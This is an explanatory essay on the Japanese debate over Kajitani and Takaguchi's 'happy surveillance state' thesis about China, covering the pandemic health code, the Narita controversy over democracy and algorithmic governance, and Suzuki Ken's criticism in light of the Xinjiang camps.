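# The Japanese debate over Kajitani Kai's "happy surveillance state"

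## What does "happy surveillance state" mean?

"Happy surveillance state" (幸福な監視国家) is a Japanese term for a system of government that gives citizens convenience and economic benefit in return for their data and uses the same data to keep order. The term comes from Kajitani and Takaguchi's (2019) book about China under Xi Jinping, *幸福な監視国家・中国* ("China, the Happy Surveillance State"). Kajitani Kai is a professor of economics at Kobe University who studied at Renmin University of China in the late 1990s. Takaguchi Kōta is a journalist who writes about China and digital technology.

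NHK Publishing released the book in August 2019 as a 254-page *shinsho*, a small paperback for general readers. It placed in the publisher Chūō Kōron's prize for *shinsho*. The book's starting question is why most Chinese people seem not to mind surveillance. The Chinese state runs a camera network known as Skynet (天網) and monitors communications, and together the government and the large technology companies hold personal information and records of behaviour on the whole population. The chapters cover the technology companies' grip on data, the "well-mannered society" that has appeared in China, fading enthusiasm for democracy, and the meaning of "public" and "private" there.

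Japanese readers in 2019 probably viewed Chinese technology with some envy as well as alarm. In a review of *デジタル化する新興国*, a study of digitalisation in emerging economies, Takaguchi (2021) wrote that Japan had spent twenty years losing in the digital field, first to American platforms and then to China.

Kajitani explained his and Takaguchi's aim in a conversation with Uno Shigeki, a political theorist at the University of Tokyo (Uno and Kajitani 2020, *コロナ禍で問い直される「国家」と「個人」*). They wanted to treat Chinese surveillance as one case of the use of technology to tighten control, which is also happening in the West and Japan. They did not want readers to see China through George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, as a leftover of Cold War terror.

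"Surveillance society" has no settled definition, as Tabata (2026) points out in *21世紀の監視社会論*, a survey of the literature. Most people take it to mean a society in which the powerful watch everyone else, and they think first of communist states full of informers, such as East Germany. Hardly anyone speaks well of such a society, so the "happy" in the title is jarring.

### How the argument runs

The argument has four steps. They are worth keeping apart, because an objection to one often leaves the others standing.

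The idea of a "happy surveillance state" starts from an exchange in which people give up data when they pay by phone or walk past a camera, and get something back, such as quicker payment, cheaper services or safer streets. They may never have explicitly agreed to this exchange. The claim is only that they find its terms at least tolerable.

Companies and the state then use the data. Kajitani showed Uno a diagram from the book that contrasts two ways of connecting citizens with those who govern them. In the older one, citizens, parliament, government and non-governmental organisations act on one another. In the newer one, technology stands between the two sides and turns people's behaviour, thoughts and desires into data. Designers use the data to shape people's surroundings in fine detail, for goals such as public safety or greater wealth. People come to do what the designers consider desirable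 without noticing, and the system covers a growing range of behaviour. Kajitani calls this arrangement "algorithmic publicness".

The technical term for such shaping is *architecture*, the design of physical or digital surroundings so that they guide behaviour without orders or persuasion. Examples include speed bumps and apps that won't let users continue until they tick a box. Tabata traces the idea in Japan to the critic Azuma Hiroki, who in 2002 and 2003 contrasted it with an older model of surveillance, the panopticon. In this prison, designed by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching, so they learn to police themselves. Architecture can guide people without teaching them to do this. That matters for the "happy" part of the thesis, because people who have nothing to fear or obey have little to resent.

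The third step is a justification. In a later article, *コロナ禍への監視国家中国と国民の対応*, Kajitani (2021) described the happy surveillance state as a union of paternalism and utilitarianism. *Utilitarianism* is the view that the right act or policy is the one that produces the most total welfare. *Paternalism* means interfering with people's choices for what someone else takes to be their own good. A person can accept one without the other. A utilitarian may think that people do best when left alone, and a paternalist may look after one person even if that makes everyone else worse off. Together, the two justify an authority that judges what would make people better off and arranges their surroundings accordingly, without having to ask them.

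Citizens in a democracy can, at least in principle, set limits on surveillance through what Kajitani calls *civic publicness* (市民的公共性), the capacity to debate common affairs and hold power to account independently of the state. They can decide which questions an algorithm may settle and which information the state may have. Citizens in China cannot. In *"Surveillance Socialization" of China and the Role of Civil Society*, an article in the annals of Japan's Society for the History of Social Thought, Kajitani (2019) wrote that with power concentrating in the Communist Party and in Xi, nobody can expect citizens to monitor government surveillance effectively. The exchange may still suit most people most of the time, but the state can change its terms whenever it likes, and citizens have no means of objecting.

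A second diagram in the conversation with Uno shows how this could happen to a democracy too. The first diagram has labels for the constraint of popular will, regulation by law (such as the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR) and civic publicness. The second replaces these with "formal democracy", "formal legitimacy" and "substantive control", and algorithms and architecture serve as the law in practice. Elections and parliaments survive in this picture, but they no longer decide much.

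### Why Kajitani sees no clear line between China and the West

The 2019 article contains the most contested claim in the thesis. According to Kajitani, most participants in the debate in Western countries and Japan had come to see the spread of surveillance as unstoppable and were now asking how civil society might check it. He then asks whether the same technology must produce a horrific dystopia of an entirely different kind in a country where civil society cannot check it.

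Kajitani sees a broadly utilitarian attitude behind the acceptance of surveillance, one that ranks convenience and security above privacy. This attitude is not unique to Chinese people. Anyone who lets a map application track their location in exchange for directions makes a similar trade on a smaller scale. He concludes that it may be impossible to draw a clear line between acceptance of surveillance in China and in the developed West.

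Kajitani compares people's motives for accepting surveillance. He does not claim that the Chinese and Japanese political systems are alike, and in the same article he assumes that they differ on the most important point, whether citizens can check the state. A commuter in Hangzhou and a commuter in Osaka may think alike about their phones, but only the one in Osaka can vote out the people who use the data.

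The claim about motives has some support from writers with no particular interest in China. Tabata quotes the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, who holds that people in information societies feel free under surveillance, and that domination is complete once freedom and surveillance become one thing. Japan fits the claim less well, by Kajitani's own account. He told Uno that Japanese people strongly resist letting the government collect and link their personal information, mainly because of the memory of the war and its aftermath. If so, a country's history affects how willing its people are to trade away their personal information, and "no clear line" is a safer conclusion than "no difference".

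The claim also explains why Kajitani, an economist writing about Chinese surveillance, turns to the theory of civil society. If China and the democracies do not differ in their motives, they must differ in their institutions, specifically those that let citizens say how far the trade may go. Kajitani sees a difficulty here, because civil society in one sense rests on people pursuing their private interests free of the state, while publicness requires them to look beyond those interests. People who are content with their private lives and well served by an algorithm may never learn to do so. The problem is worse in China, partly because scholars there disagree about what "civil society" means, with definitions that tend to follow their politics. Uno drew another, older reason out of Kajitani's work: associations between the individual and the state have traditionally been weak in China, so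 technology now connects the two directly.

### A worked example

Suppose a company runs a payment app and uses the payment records to compute credit scores. This example is hypothetical, but payment companies' apps did supply data for the "health code" that China used to rate infection risk during the pandemic. A woman who sells noodles from a stall takes all her payments through the app. She has no collateral, and no bank has ever lent to her. But the company has two years of her sales records, and based on them it offers her a loan for a second stall.

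She gains, and so do the lender, who loses less to bad debts, and her customers, who get more noodles. The company sees every transaction, the lender sees a score, and she sees the score but not the formula. After a while she notices that her score goes up when she pays her electricity bill early, so she starts paying early, though nobody told her to. The system has changed her behavior through architecture, and it is hard to call that oppressive. If the company then caps her spending on lottery tickets because gamblers tend to regret it, the system becomes paternalist as well.

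The app could become coercive in several ways without looking any different. The police could ask the company for a list of everyone who paid at her stall on the evening of a demonstration. Officials could lower the score of anyone who petitions the government. Or landlords, railways and schools could all begin to require a good score, which would make the app compulsory in practice. Without independent courts and newspapers, which might help her learn of these changes and fight them, she may only find that her loan has not come through.

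In an invented example, 999 users each gain 10 units of welfare from the system, while one user loses 5,000 because the police detain her on the strength of her payment records. The net gain is 4,990 units, so a simple utilitarian approves. The usual objection is that no amount of convenience for the many justifies detaining one innocent person. A more careful utilitarian can reply that the sum omits the fear that spreads once people hear of the detention, and the further abuses that will follow if officials get away with it. This may well be right, but nobody can count those harms unless someone is free to report the detention, so even the utilitarian defence of the system depends on civic publicness.

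### Description, explanation and evaluation

Readers of the thesis often run together three claims that need different kinds of support.

One meaning is descriptive, that most Chinese people accept digital surveillance. Surveys could in principle settle this if they asked about surveillance directly. *政治制度と「文化」*, Kajitani's (2021) essay on culture and the pandemic, reports that about 80 per cent of Chinese respondents to the World Values Survey said they trusted their government a great deal or quite a lot, a far higher share than in other major countries. But trusting the government is different from accepting surveillance, and a person can do either without the other. Respondents in an authoritarian state may also feel unsafe telling an interviewer that they distrust the government.

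The phrase can also be read as an explanation, that people accept surveillance because it brings them convenience and safety. This explanation could be false even if the description is true. People might acquiesce because they know little about what the state collects, because complaining is dangerous, or because they have no alternative. All of these would look like contentment to a visitor. We could distinguish them by seeing how people behave when they learn more or can refuse without penalty, but both are hard to observe in China.

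The evaluation, that the arrangement is good, does not follow from either. The word "utilitarianism" can confuse readers here because the thesis uses it both for an attitude that Kajitani attributes to ordinary people, which belongs to the explanation, and for a moral theory that might justify the system. Someone can say that people reason in a utilitarian way about their data without thinking that they reason well. Kajitani does not think the system is good. He told Uno that he could not endorse the move towards a Chinese type of surveillance society, and that opponents needed to set some positive value against it, beyond a vague feeling that it was creepy. Still, "happy" is usually a word of praise, so a reader who knows only the title could take it as approval.

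The confusion matters most for Xinjiang, the region in north-western China that is home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. The National Diet Library's catalogue lists five chapter titles for the book, perhaps not all of them, and none mentions the region, but the book does discuss it. Kajitani reports that a review by the legal scholar Suzuki Ken accused the book of lending legitimacy to a dictatorship but gave it some credit for pointing out the inhumanity of the internment camps there. Kajitani's summary of a hostile review is little evidence of how much space the camps get or how they fit into the argument, but it shows that the book did not present Chinese surveillance as benign everywhere.

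"Most Chinese people" can be content while a minority of several million is not, and that minority's discontent barely changes a national average. A Uyghur in a camp gets no convenience in return for the data the state takes.

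## How was the thesis used in Japanese debates on the pandemic, democracy and AI?

### A set text for a reading group

The book's admirers seem to have written little about what they admired in it. The clearest sign of readers' interest is *闇の自己啓発* ("Dark Self-Improvement"), a book that grew out of an online reading group and was published by Hayakawa in January 2021. The group's four members, Enaga Izumi, Kizawa Satoshi, Hideshisu and Yakusho Akatsuki, chose Kajitani and Takaguchi's book as the reading for their chapter on China. That chapter follows one on the dark web, the part of the internet accessible only with special software.

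The publisher's description of the book presents the dark web and China as two extreme societies that reveal how human beings work. This is close to Kajitani's view that Chinese surveillance is one example of something more general. But the group's choice of the book doesn't show that they agreed with it, and they may have wanted to argue with it.

In notes on the China chapter, an anonymous reader draws a stranger conclusion from the thesis. The reader reasons that if people everywhere, whatever their schooling, fail to debate common affairs in a shared forum, then deliberation cannot work and only a "super-AI" could achieve what utilitarians want. The alternative, in the reader's view, would be to drive those who cannot deliberate into "slums". A well-known economist soon seriously proposed something similar.

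### The health code

The best-known example of the thesis is China's pandemic health code, which depended on infrastructure that already existed for other purposes. Takaguchi dates this infrastructure to 2014 in a book on China's containment of Covid-19, according to a review by Moriyama Hiroyuki of the Asahi Research Center (2022). Full 4G service began at the end of that year, and by then everyone aged 16 or over had an identity card with a chip, so a phone could be linked to a verified person.

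During the epidemic, the code combined location data from apps such as Alipay and WeChat Pay with public transport records and personal health information. It gave each person a colour based on their risk of infection. Possible carriers got yellow or red and could no longer enter restaurants and many other places.

Kajitani thought China's response to the pandemic made his thesis plainer, because it was openly paternalistic and utilitarian. The government sealed off Wuhan, quickly built isolation hospitals, sent in medical staff from across the country and used phone data to enforce quarantine. He writes that such measures would once have met too much resistance even in China, but that they were clearly the best way to stop infections.

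The code is an awkward example of a *happy* exchange, though. A shopper who dislikes payment apps can at least try to pay cash, while someone who refused the code lost access to much of the city, so its wide use is little evidence of whether people agreed to it. The benefit also differed from quicker payment, because fewer infections protect everyone, including people who hand over no data. Each person therefore has a reason to leave it to others to hand over theirs. This is a standard and respectable argument for compulsion, but it holds whether or not people are content.

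People were not content at first, either. On 20 January 2020 the government admitted that the virus passed from person to person, and anger at the local cover-up spread online. Li Wenliang, a Wuhan eye doctor whom the authorities had punished for "spreading rumours" about the disease, died of it on 7 February. The same month the authorities detained two citizen journalists, Chen Qiushi and Fang Bin. In an open letter, well-known professors and human rights lawyers blamed the epidemic on the denial of people's right to know.

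In Kajitani's account this criticism faded once containment began to work. Good results probably did win people over, but detentions also discourage critics.

Takaguchi was less comfortable with the outcome than a believer in happy surveillance would be. Moriyama reports that Takaguchi compares two unattractive worlds: one where governments protect free speech and so respond too late to false health information, and one where people get scientifically correct health information as a by-product of a dictatorship's censorship. Takaguchi wants neither and doubts that anyone can combine the advantages of both.

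### The quarrel over the "people's war"

Some intellectuals on the left did not share these doubts. The Xi government called its campaign against the virus a "people's war", Mao Zedong's term for fighting imperialism by mobilising masses of peasants and workers. Kajitani cites the Kyoto University scholar Ōta Izuru, who found that Chinese newspapers and television in early 2020 repeatedly referred to Mao's 1950s campaign against schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease.

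Wang Hui, a professor at Tsinghua University and a leading thinker of China's New Left, took up the comparison in April 2020 in an essay for the 150th anniversary of Lenin's birth. Wang wrote that the Communist Party had wisely drawn on the tradition of people's war, and that Western commentators who attributed China's response to centralised rule had missed the power of popular mobilisation. The Japanese scholar Hane Jirō made much the same argument in *物的中国* (2020). Hane called China's success a "victory of science" and compared Japan's policy of tracing clusters of infection to fortune-telling.

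Kajitani's reply focuses on the word "people" (人民). When Mao used it, he at least meant to overcome capitalism's class divisions. Kajitani examines whether Xi's campaign did anything similar by looking at how the government treated those who lost their work.

Japan, the United States and other large economies gave cash to households and compensated businesses that had to close. China gave almost no direct compensation and instead spent on "new infrastructure" such as 5G networks, data centres, AI and smart factories, a policy that Kajitani calls, with some hesitation over the word, "neoliberal". The official urban unemployment rate reached 6.2 per cent in February 2020. A Japanese bank's research unit, which he cites, estimated that the true rate in March was about 20 per cent, or 70 to 80 million people. More than 70 per cent of them were migrant workers from the countryside, who had the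 weakest safety net.

In Kajitani's account, society got through the crisis because these workers were so easy to dismiss and rehire. Under "employee sharing", manufacturers and technology companies temporarily took on staff from closed restaurants, hotels and supermarkets. Premier Li Keqiang praised the "street-stall economy" in the hope that informal trade would absorb others. Food delivery and other gig work also helped to hide the problem. Kajitani concludes that talk of one "people" lumped the heads of technology companies together with migrant workers, although the companies' huge profits depended on the workers' disproportionate burden. He accuses Wang, Hane and the Xi government of deception for leaving this out.

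His figures show that the campaign was not a victory for workers and peasants as a class, as Wang's comparison with Mao implies it was. They do not show that containment failed, and migrant workers were among those it protected from the virus. The figures also cast doubt on the phrase "happy surveillance state", because a hotel cleaner and a software manager might have given up the same location data and got the same protection, but the cleaner was far more likely to lose her wages.

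Kajitani did not think China's liberals had a ready answer either. The historian Xu Jilin defends universal values in the tradition of Kant and Rawls, but wants to pursue them through a "new *tianxia*" (天下, "all under heaven"), a Confucian idea of world order without the old claim that China is its centre. In Japan, Koyasu Nobukuni objected that this was still a retelling of empire. Iwata Masayuki objected that Xu ignored the economic advantages that had let Britain and America modernise without abandoning universal values. Kajitani partly agrees with Iwata, arguing that a universalism that leaves out the economy has little to offer on inequality and is therefore a weak alternative to a government that delivers wealth and security.

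### After November 2022

Kajitani wrote these essays in 2021, when zero-Covid, the policy of stamping out every outbreak, still looked like a success. In late November 2022, a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed at least ten people. ChinaFile's *China in Protest* describes how word spread that lockdown rules might have contributed to the deaths, and crowds in several cities called for an end to zero-Covid. In *The A4 Movement*, Thornton (2023) counts protests in twenty-one provinces and on more than two hundred campuses. The government dropped the policy soon afterwards. Thornton thinks the protests affected the timing of that decision but were not its main cause.

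The protests raised the question of whether most Chinese people accept surveillance, but protests alone cannot show that strict pandemic measures lacked wide support. *Unwritten Endings* (Chan, 2023) therefore goes too far in concluding that they "debunked the myth" of such support. *Breaking Out of Xi's Great Prison* (Wu, 2022) puts the number of protesters in the hundreds of thousands, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the population. Discontent was surely much more widespread, since most discontented people will not risk arrest, but the number of protesters cannot show whether a majority was discontented. People may also have supported the measures in 2020 and turned against them by 2022.

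The protesters' demands matter as much as their numbers. Wu reports that some wanted only small adjustments to zero-Covid, while others demanded civil rights. Wan (2025), in *What Were the True Demands of the "Blank Paper" Protests?*, judges the demands "Not Revolutionary, Mostly Moderate". If so, most protesters were objecting to a policy that had become unbearable, and their protest is weaker evidence of what they thought of cameras or payment data.

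The protests count against a strong version of the thesis, in which convenience and safety make people generally content with what the state does. They count less against a weaker version, in which people accept surveillance as long as they benefit from it. But the weaker version is impossible to disprove if calm shows that people like the exchange and protest shows only that its terms have got worse. A better test would be whether people object to surveillance even while they benefit from it.

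Ollier-Malaterre (2023) comes closer to such a test in *Living with Digital Surveillance in China*, which draws on in-depth interviews. Many of the people she interviewed regarded digital surveillance as indispensable in China but also had misgivings and objections, which sounds more like ambivalence than happiness. Interviews like these cannot measure how common the attitude is, but they can show that "accepts surveillance" covers more than one state of mind.

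Kajitani's hardest claim to defend is one he added in 2021 as part of his theory of recognition, that a dictatorship had not simply forced containment on people. This may fairly describe the first year, but by the end the state was enforcing the policy against open opposition.

### Narita and the "defeat of democracy"

The early success of containment also contributed to a Japanese argument about democracy. In August 2021 Narita Yūsuke, an economist at Yale University, published an article in the *Nihon Keizai Shimbun*, Japan's main business newspaper. He plotted countries' scores on a democracy index from V-Dem, a Swedish research institute, against their average economic growth from 2001 to 2019 and their Covid deaths per million people. More democratic countries had higher death rates and, from 2019 to 2020, a steeper economic fall. Narita called the century so far "defeat after defeat"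 for democracy. He suggested that people might escape democracy by moving to independent states and cities that compete for residents and companies.

The political scientists Higashijima Masaaki of Tohoku University and Annaka Susumu of Waseda University replied within weeks that authoritarian governments have a motive to hide bad news, so their published death counts may be too low. When the analysis also included a measure of how trustworthy each country's data are, the link between democracy and Covid deaths was no longer statistically significant.

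In an invented example, a democracy and a dictatorship each lose 1,000 people per million to the virus. The democracy records 90 per cent of its deaths and the dictatorship 30 per cent, so the published figures are 900 and 300. The democracy's death rate therefore appears three times as high, although the actual rates are the same.

In the literary magazine *Gunzō* that November, Kajitani accepted the criticism and called Narita's argument naive, but he thought it would be dangerous to dismiss it. He pointed out that nobody knew how far the published counts fell short of the true numbers, and that undercounting during an exponential outbreak with overwhelmed hospitals means something different from undercounting when an outbreak is more or less under control.

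He also saw a problem in the statistics. Democracy and transparency go together so closely that it is hard to tell whether dictatorships hid deaths or democracies failed to prevent them. The usual model for this kind of analysis is

reported deaths = *a* + *b* × democracy + *c* × transparency + error.

If democracy and transparency have a correlation of *r*, the standard error of the estimate of *b* grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − *r*²), other things being equal. With an *r* of 0.9, again an invented figure, the factor is about 2.3. An estimate that had been three standard errors from zero, and clearly significant, would then be only 1.3 from zero and no longer significant, even if its size stayed the same. So a result can lose significance because transparency explains the difference in deaths, or because democracy and transparency are too closely correlated to separate their effects. Higashijima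 and Annaka showed that Narita had not proved his case, but not that democracies had done as well as dictatorships.

Even a strong correlation would not show what causes what. Poor countries often grow faster than rich ones because they can adopt technology that already exists, and many poor countries are undemocratic, so their growth may have nothing to do with dictatorship. Age, wealth and geography affect how many people a virus kills.

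Kajitani suggests that culture may be a missing factor. On the World Values Survey's map of national attitudes, China and Taiwan are at almost the same point on the scale from survival to self-expression values, although China is a dictatorship and Taiwan a democracy. Societies that put survival first might accept strict controls under either system. He adds that indices of democracy and transparency may partly measure how closely a country's values match those of rich Western societies. This is a suggestion rather than a result, and he concedes that culture is hard to quantify.

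Kajitani's last point, which does not depend on the data, follows Ulrich Beck, the German sociologist who wrote *Risk Society*. He separates natural dangers from those that people create when they try to protect themselves, such as an overbearing state. Democracy is good at limiting the second kind, but not necessarily at stopping a new virus. Even democracies that contained Covid-19 had to restrict freedom and so, as he puts it, suspend democratic principles for a time.

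Kajitani does not mention the 2019 book in this essay, but he raises the same worry. If citizens come to judge governments only by how well they protect life and wealth, a government that cannot be voted out may look like the better choice.

Narita went further in *22世紀の民主主義* ("Democracy in the 22nd Century", 2022). According to a review by Sugitani Kazuya (2023) of Iwate Prefectural University, Narita proposes that computers gather data on what people want, including from behaviour they are not conscious of, and that algorithms choose the policies most likely to deliver it. This "unconscious democracy" would need no elections or deliberation, and politicians would be mascots, a role cats could fill equally well.

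Sugitani makes three objections. First, preferences change from day to day, so a system that follows them instantly might be unable to decide anything, and the slowness of elections may be a merit. Second, evidence cannot settle some questions, such as whether Japan should amend Article 9, the clause of its constitution that renounces war. The answer depends partly on how people see the country's past and what they want it to become. Third, a system that treats every preference as data and tries to satisfy it gives people no occasion to ask which preferences are worth having. Sugitani regards this as a symptom of nihilism.

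Sugitani does not discuss Kajitani, but the objections apply to what Kajitani calls "algorithmic publicness", in which data about behaviour replace debate. Narita recommends such a system, while Kajitani fears it. The anonymous reader of the reading group's book had come to the same idea differently, after despairing of deliberation.

### Digital governance and AI

Itō Asei, an economist at the University of Tokyo, gives a reason people might accept the exchange of data for services even if Chinese attitudes to privacy are not unusual. According to Takaguchi's review of *デジタル化する新興国*, Itō found that new digital services often spread fastest where older institutions are missing. If buyers and sellers cannot trust each other, a platform that vouches for both is very valuable, and where there are few cash machines, people go straight to paying by phone. Loose regulation also helps because companies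 can try more things.

On this account, the exchange is most attractive where people have the least to fall back on and are least able to defend themselves if it goes wrong. Takaguchi notes Itō's warning that fake news is more dangerous in emerging economies, which lack news organisations able to check facts. Itō also discusses how digital technology can strengthen authoritarian rule. Takaguchi doesn't connect these points with his book with Kajitani, though they support the book's explanation better than much of its material on China alone.

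Miyata Hiroaki defends the large-scale use of data as an ideal. In *データ立国論* (2021) he imagines a "data resonance society" that uses data to give each person what suits them best. His slogan replaces "number" with "diversity" in Jeremy Bentham's "greatest happiness of the greatest number". This addresses one complaint about utilitarianism, that it serves the average person at the expense of unusual ones, but it does not settle who controls the data, the question that most troubles Kajitani. Tabata considers Miyata's idea close to a "good surveillance society".

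Tabata's survey also gives a rough indication of the influence of the "happy surveillance state". It covers several dozen books from Japan and abroad, including one on the surveillance of Uyghurs and one on living with digital surveillance in China, but does not mention Kajitani and Takaguchi's book in the text or the references. One survey is weak evidence, but evidently not every Japanese writer on surveillance has to address the phrase. Tabata also observes that Japanese critics mostly attack the state, while Western critics more often attack technology companies as well, and a thesis about companies and the state working together fits neither approach very well.

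More recent writing tends to use the term "digital authoritarianism". *第11回 デジタル権威主義とは何か* (2026), an essay in Akashi Shoten's online magazine webあかし, traces the term to 2011. The term overtook the older "networked authoritarianism" after 2018, probably because AI and other technologies had widened the subject beyond the internet. The essay recommends a definition by Tony Roberts and Marjoke Oosterom, who started from 4,840 papers and closely analysed 32. In their definition, someone with power uses digital technology for a repressive act, such as surveillance or disinformation. The act has an immediate effect, such as silencing dissent, and is intended to keep or gain political power.

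This definition only partly overlaps with the happy surveillance state. A payment app that pleases its users and silences nobody would not meet it unless officials used the app's records against protesters to stay in power. The Japanese political scientist Ōsawa Suguru, whom the essay also discusses, comes closer to Kajitani and Takaguchi's subject by including "co-optation", or winning people over with political, social and economic rewards. Roberts and Oosterom apply the term to democracies and private companies as well as dictatorships, much as Kajitani rejects the idea that surveillance is peculiar to China. Writers who study the same governments can reach similar views independently, so these similarities are not evidence that the 2019 book influenced them.

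Kajitani and Takaguchi have since written another book together, on the limits of China's economy. A profile of Takaguchi by the Japan Forum on International Relations gives the book's title in English as *China as It Peaks Out* and lists AI among his research interests. The book's subject bears on their earlier thesis, whether or not they intended it to, because the state has less to offer citizens in exchange for their data if growth slows.

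## Does the thesis excuse coercion?

### Suzuki's objection

Suzuki Ken, who teaches law at Meiji University, reviewed the book in 2020 in *現代中国* ("Modern China"), no. 94. According to Kajitani's reply the following year, Suzuki credited the book for criticising the Xinjiang camps and for arguing that citizens must control surveillance technology, but concluded that it gives a seal of approval (お墨付き) to a dictatorship's drive for a thoroughgoing surveillance state. Kajitani calls this verdict one-sided, and his summary may leave out some of Suzuki's reasons because he is responding to criticism of his own work.

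If the summary is right, Suzuki thought a book could condemn the camps in Xinjiang and still help the government that runs them, and he did not accuse this book of ignoring Xinjiang.

The charge that the thesis excuses coercion could be about what Kajitani and Takaguchi meant or about how their book affects readers. The charge about intent is hard to sustain, because Kajitani had told Uno that he could not endorse a move towards Chinese-style surveillance. The charge about the book's effect is more serious, because a reader in Tokyo who learns that most Chinese people are content, and that Japanese people might well accept the same exchange, may decide that there is little to protest about, whatever the book says about the camps.

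Suzuki had recent reasons to worry about the Chinese state. In *3つの華人政体間の互動史*, an October 2020 essay on relations between China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, Suzuki wrote that Hong Kong's new national security law had fundamentally changed "one country, two systems", the arrangement that had given the city its autonomy. The phrase "happy surveillance state" doesn't always soften a reader's view of China, though. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation uses it alongside "digital Leninism" to describe the Communist Party's growing concentration of power and its use of technology to govern.

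### Kajitani's reply

Kajitani starts from a distinction in Amartya Sen's *The Idea of Justice*. *Transcendental institutionalism*, which Sen associates with Kant and Rawls, means working out what perfectly just institutions would look like and judging societies by how closely they match. Sen prefers to compare arrangements people could actually have and ask whether a change removes some injustice. He argues that being told the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture in the world doesn't help someone choose between a Picasso and a Dalí. On Sen's approach, a society far from the ideal still deserves credit when it improves.

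Kajitani considers Suzuki's review a typical piece of transcendental institutionalism. On his reading, Suzuki's priority is to refuse China recognition because it falls far short of the benchmark. Kajitani says he cannot make sense of the review any other way.

"Recognition" (承認) is a term from Hegel, which Kajitani takes from a book by the economist Carsten Herrmann-Pillath and the philosopher Ivan Boldyrev. It covers people's acceptance of one another and their attitude to institutions, which they may accept or try to change. Herrmann-Pillath and Boldyrev think recognition comes before incentives, whereas mainstream economics explains why people follow rules by pointing to rewards and penalties. In their view, an incentive works as part of an institution that people already recognise. For example, borrowers who think they ought to return library books on time take a late fee as a reproach,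 while other borrowers treat it as just the price of keeping a book longer.

The pandemic is Kajitani's main example. Even after China's methods had proved effective, he wrote, nobody in the West or Japan was calling for their own governments to copy those methods. He infers that a society must also accept a policy, even if it is medically correct and brings the greatest happiness to the greatest number.

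He concludes from this that universal norms develop as people with different values deal with one another and rethink what they had taken to be universal, a process that requires mutual recognition from the start. Nobody can derive such norms from an abstract idea of human nature or perfect institutions and then hand them to a society from outside. Kajitani therefore rejects the view he attributes to Suzuki, that one cannot both stress the problems China shares with the democracies and criticise the injustices happening in China. He wants outsiders to press China over specific human rights abuses without measuring it against a ready-made ideal.

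The article does not defend the Chinese government. Its subtitle is "Beyond Utilitarianism", and it also attacks the "people's war" writers who praised Beijing.

### Xinjiang by Sen's standard

Sen's method is to judge whether things are getting better, and in Xinjiang they got much worse. Kumakura Jun (2021), in *米中関係のなかの新疆問題*, a commentary on Xinjiang in US–China relations, dates the change to the mid-2010s. The Chinese government had treated protests by local Muslims as terrorism since the 1990s. After Chen Quanguo became the region's party secretary in August 2016, the government went from responding to attacks to trying to prevent them by removing their causes. It used AI to watch the population on a scale that Kumakura considers unparalleled, and it detained Uyghurs and other Muslims for what they might do.

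In *習近平政権が進める国民統合*, a later study of national integration under Xi, Kumakura describes spyware apps and big data being used alongside home visits by officials. The authorities apparently used the results to choose whom to send to the camps. This is an extreme form of predictive policing, in which the police act on a forecast of who will offend.

Kumakura notes that there was long little evidence for the usual estimate of a million or more detainees. In September 2020, the Chinese government reported in a white paper that Xinjiang had trained an average of 1.288 million workers a year, counting repeat trainees more than once. Some observers took this as a count of detainees. The figure is a poor substitute because it may include people on ordinary courses, but the government has published nothing better.

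The anthropologist Darren Byler interviewed some of the visiting officials and their families. In *Violent Paternalism* (2018), he reports that from 2017 the state assigned more than a million civilians to week-long stays with Muslim families, as their "relatives". The visitors noted whether anyone greeted a neighbour in Arabic or kept a Quran. They might offer their host a beer, or bring meat for dumplings and wait to see if the family asked what kind it was. They then recommended who could stay at home and who should go to a camp, and their forms went into security databases.

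A critic can compare Xinjiang in 2015 with Xinjiang in 2018 and condemn the change without having an ideal state in mind. The earlier period already had land seizures and police brutality, which makes the comparison more useful. Kajitani could accept all this, since his book condemned the camps.

Suzuki's complaint that the book's description of China makes repression more respectable is also compatible with Sen's method, because a critic can compare the likely effects of two descriptions without mentioning perfect institutions. So Kajitani is wrong to think that only a transcendental institutionalist could have written the review. But a claim about effects needs evidence, such as officials citing the book or readers who came to think less badly of the camps, and Kajitani mentions none in his summary.

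### Who is happy?

The Chinese government's case for the camps closely resembles the justification that Kajitani and Takaguchi identified. Kumakura describes it as a fusion of "counter-terrorism" and "poverty eradication". The government calls the camps vocational training centres and argues that training gets poor people into work, which makes the region stable and everyone safer. This argument is paternalist because the detainees supposedly benefit, and utilitarian because the country supposedly does too. The book's analysis therefore fits Xinjiang rather well, even though "happy surveillance state" is a very poor description of the region.

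Most Chinese people seem to accept the policy. Kumakura found almost no criticism of it in mainland opinion, even among relatively liberal intellectuals. In 2021 he said this was because Chinese society doesn't generally object to job training, help with finding work or limits on births, and because many people still feel like victims of attacks blamed on Uyghurs, not because of censorship. In the later study he adds that constant publicity about stamping out terrorism also played a part. The two explanations are compatible, but they make the acceptance hard to interpret, because someone who believes the camps are vocational schools has not approved of mass detention.

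One defence of "happy" is that it describes the ordinary case. Chin and Lin (2022), discussing their book *Surveillance State*, call it a misconception that digital surveillance in China is about oppression. They say events in Xinjiang go beyond anything Orwell imagined, but contrast the region with wealthy cities such as Hangzhou. Someone could reasonably write about Hangzhou without making Xinjiang the main subject.

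The two cannot be separated entirely, though, because some of the majority's benefits come from what the state does to the minority. A young man from Guangdong who worked for a tourism bureau in Xinjiang told Byler that he was no longer afraid to enter a Uyghur village. His relief was presumably genuine, but the state had produced it by detaining villagers and sending officials to live with their families. A description that includes his relief ought to include the villagers and their families too.

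Whether a group is a minority depends on the area one considers. Kumakura points out that the groups China classes as minorities make up more than half of Xinjiang's population. "Happy" may fairly describe many people's experience of surveillance in China, but calling the state itself "happy" leaves out the people who suffer most from that surveillance.

### Recognising a society and recognising a regime

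Kajitani's argument about recognition shifts between states and societies. He describes the position he rejects as denying recognition to a *state* that commits grave abuses, but when he gives his own view, he writes mostly about living alongside *societies* with different values. A Japanese scholar can take Chinese colleagues seriously, and try to understand why they don't mind cameras, without accepting that the Communist Party speaks for them. Uyghurs also belong to Chinese society, at least in the government's own view, and recognising that society should include listening to them.

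Governments also have to conduct diplomacy with regimes they dislike, and doing so doesn't imply approval. Suzuki could therefore favour talks with Beijing and still object to calling its system happy.

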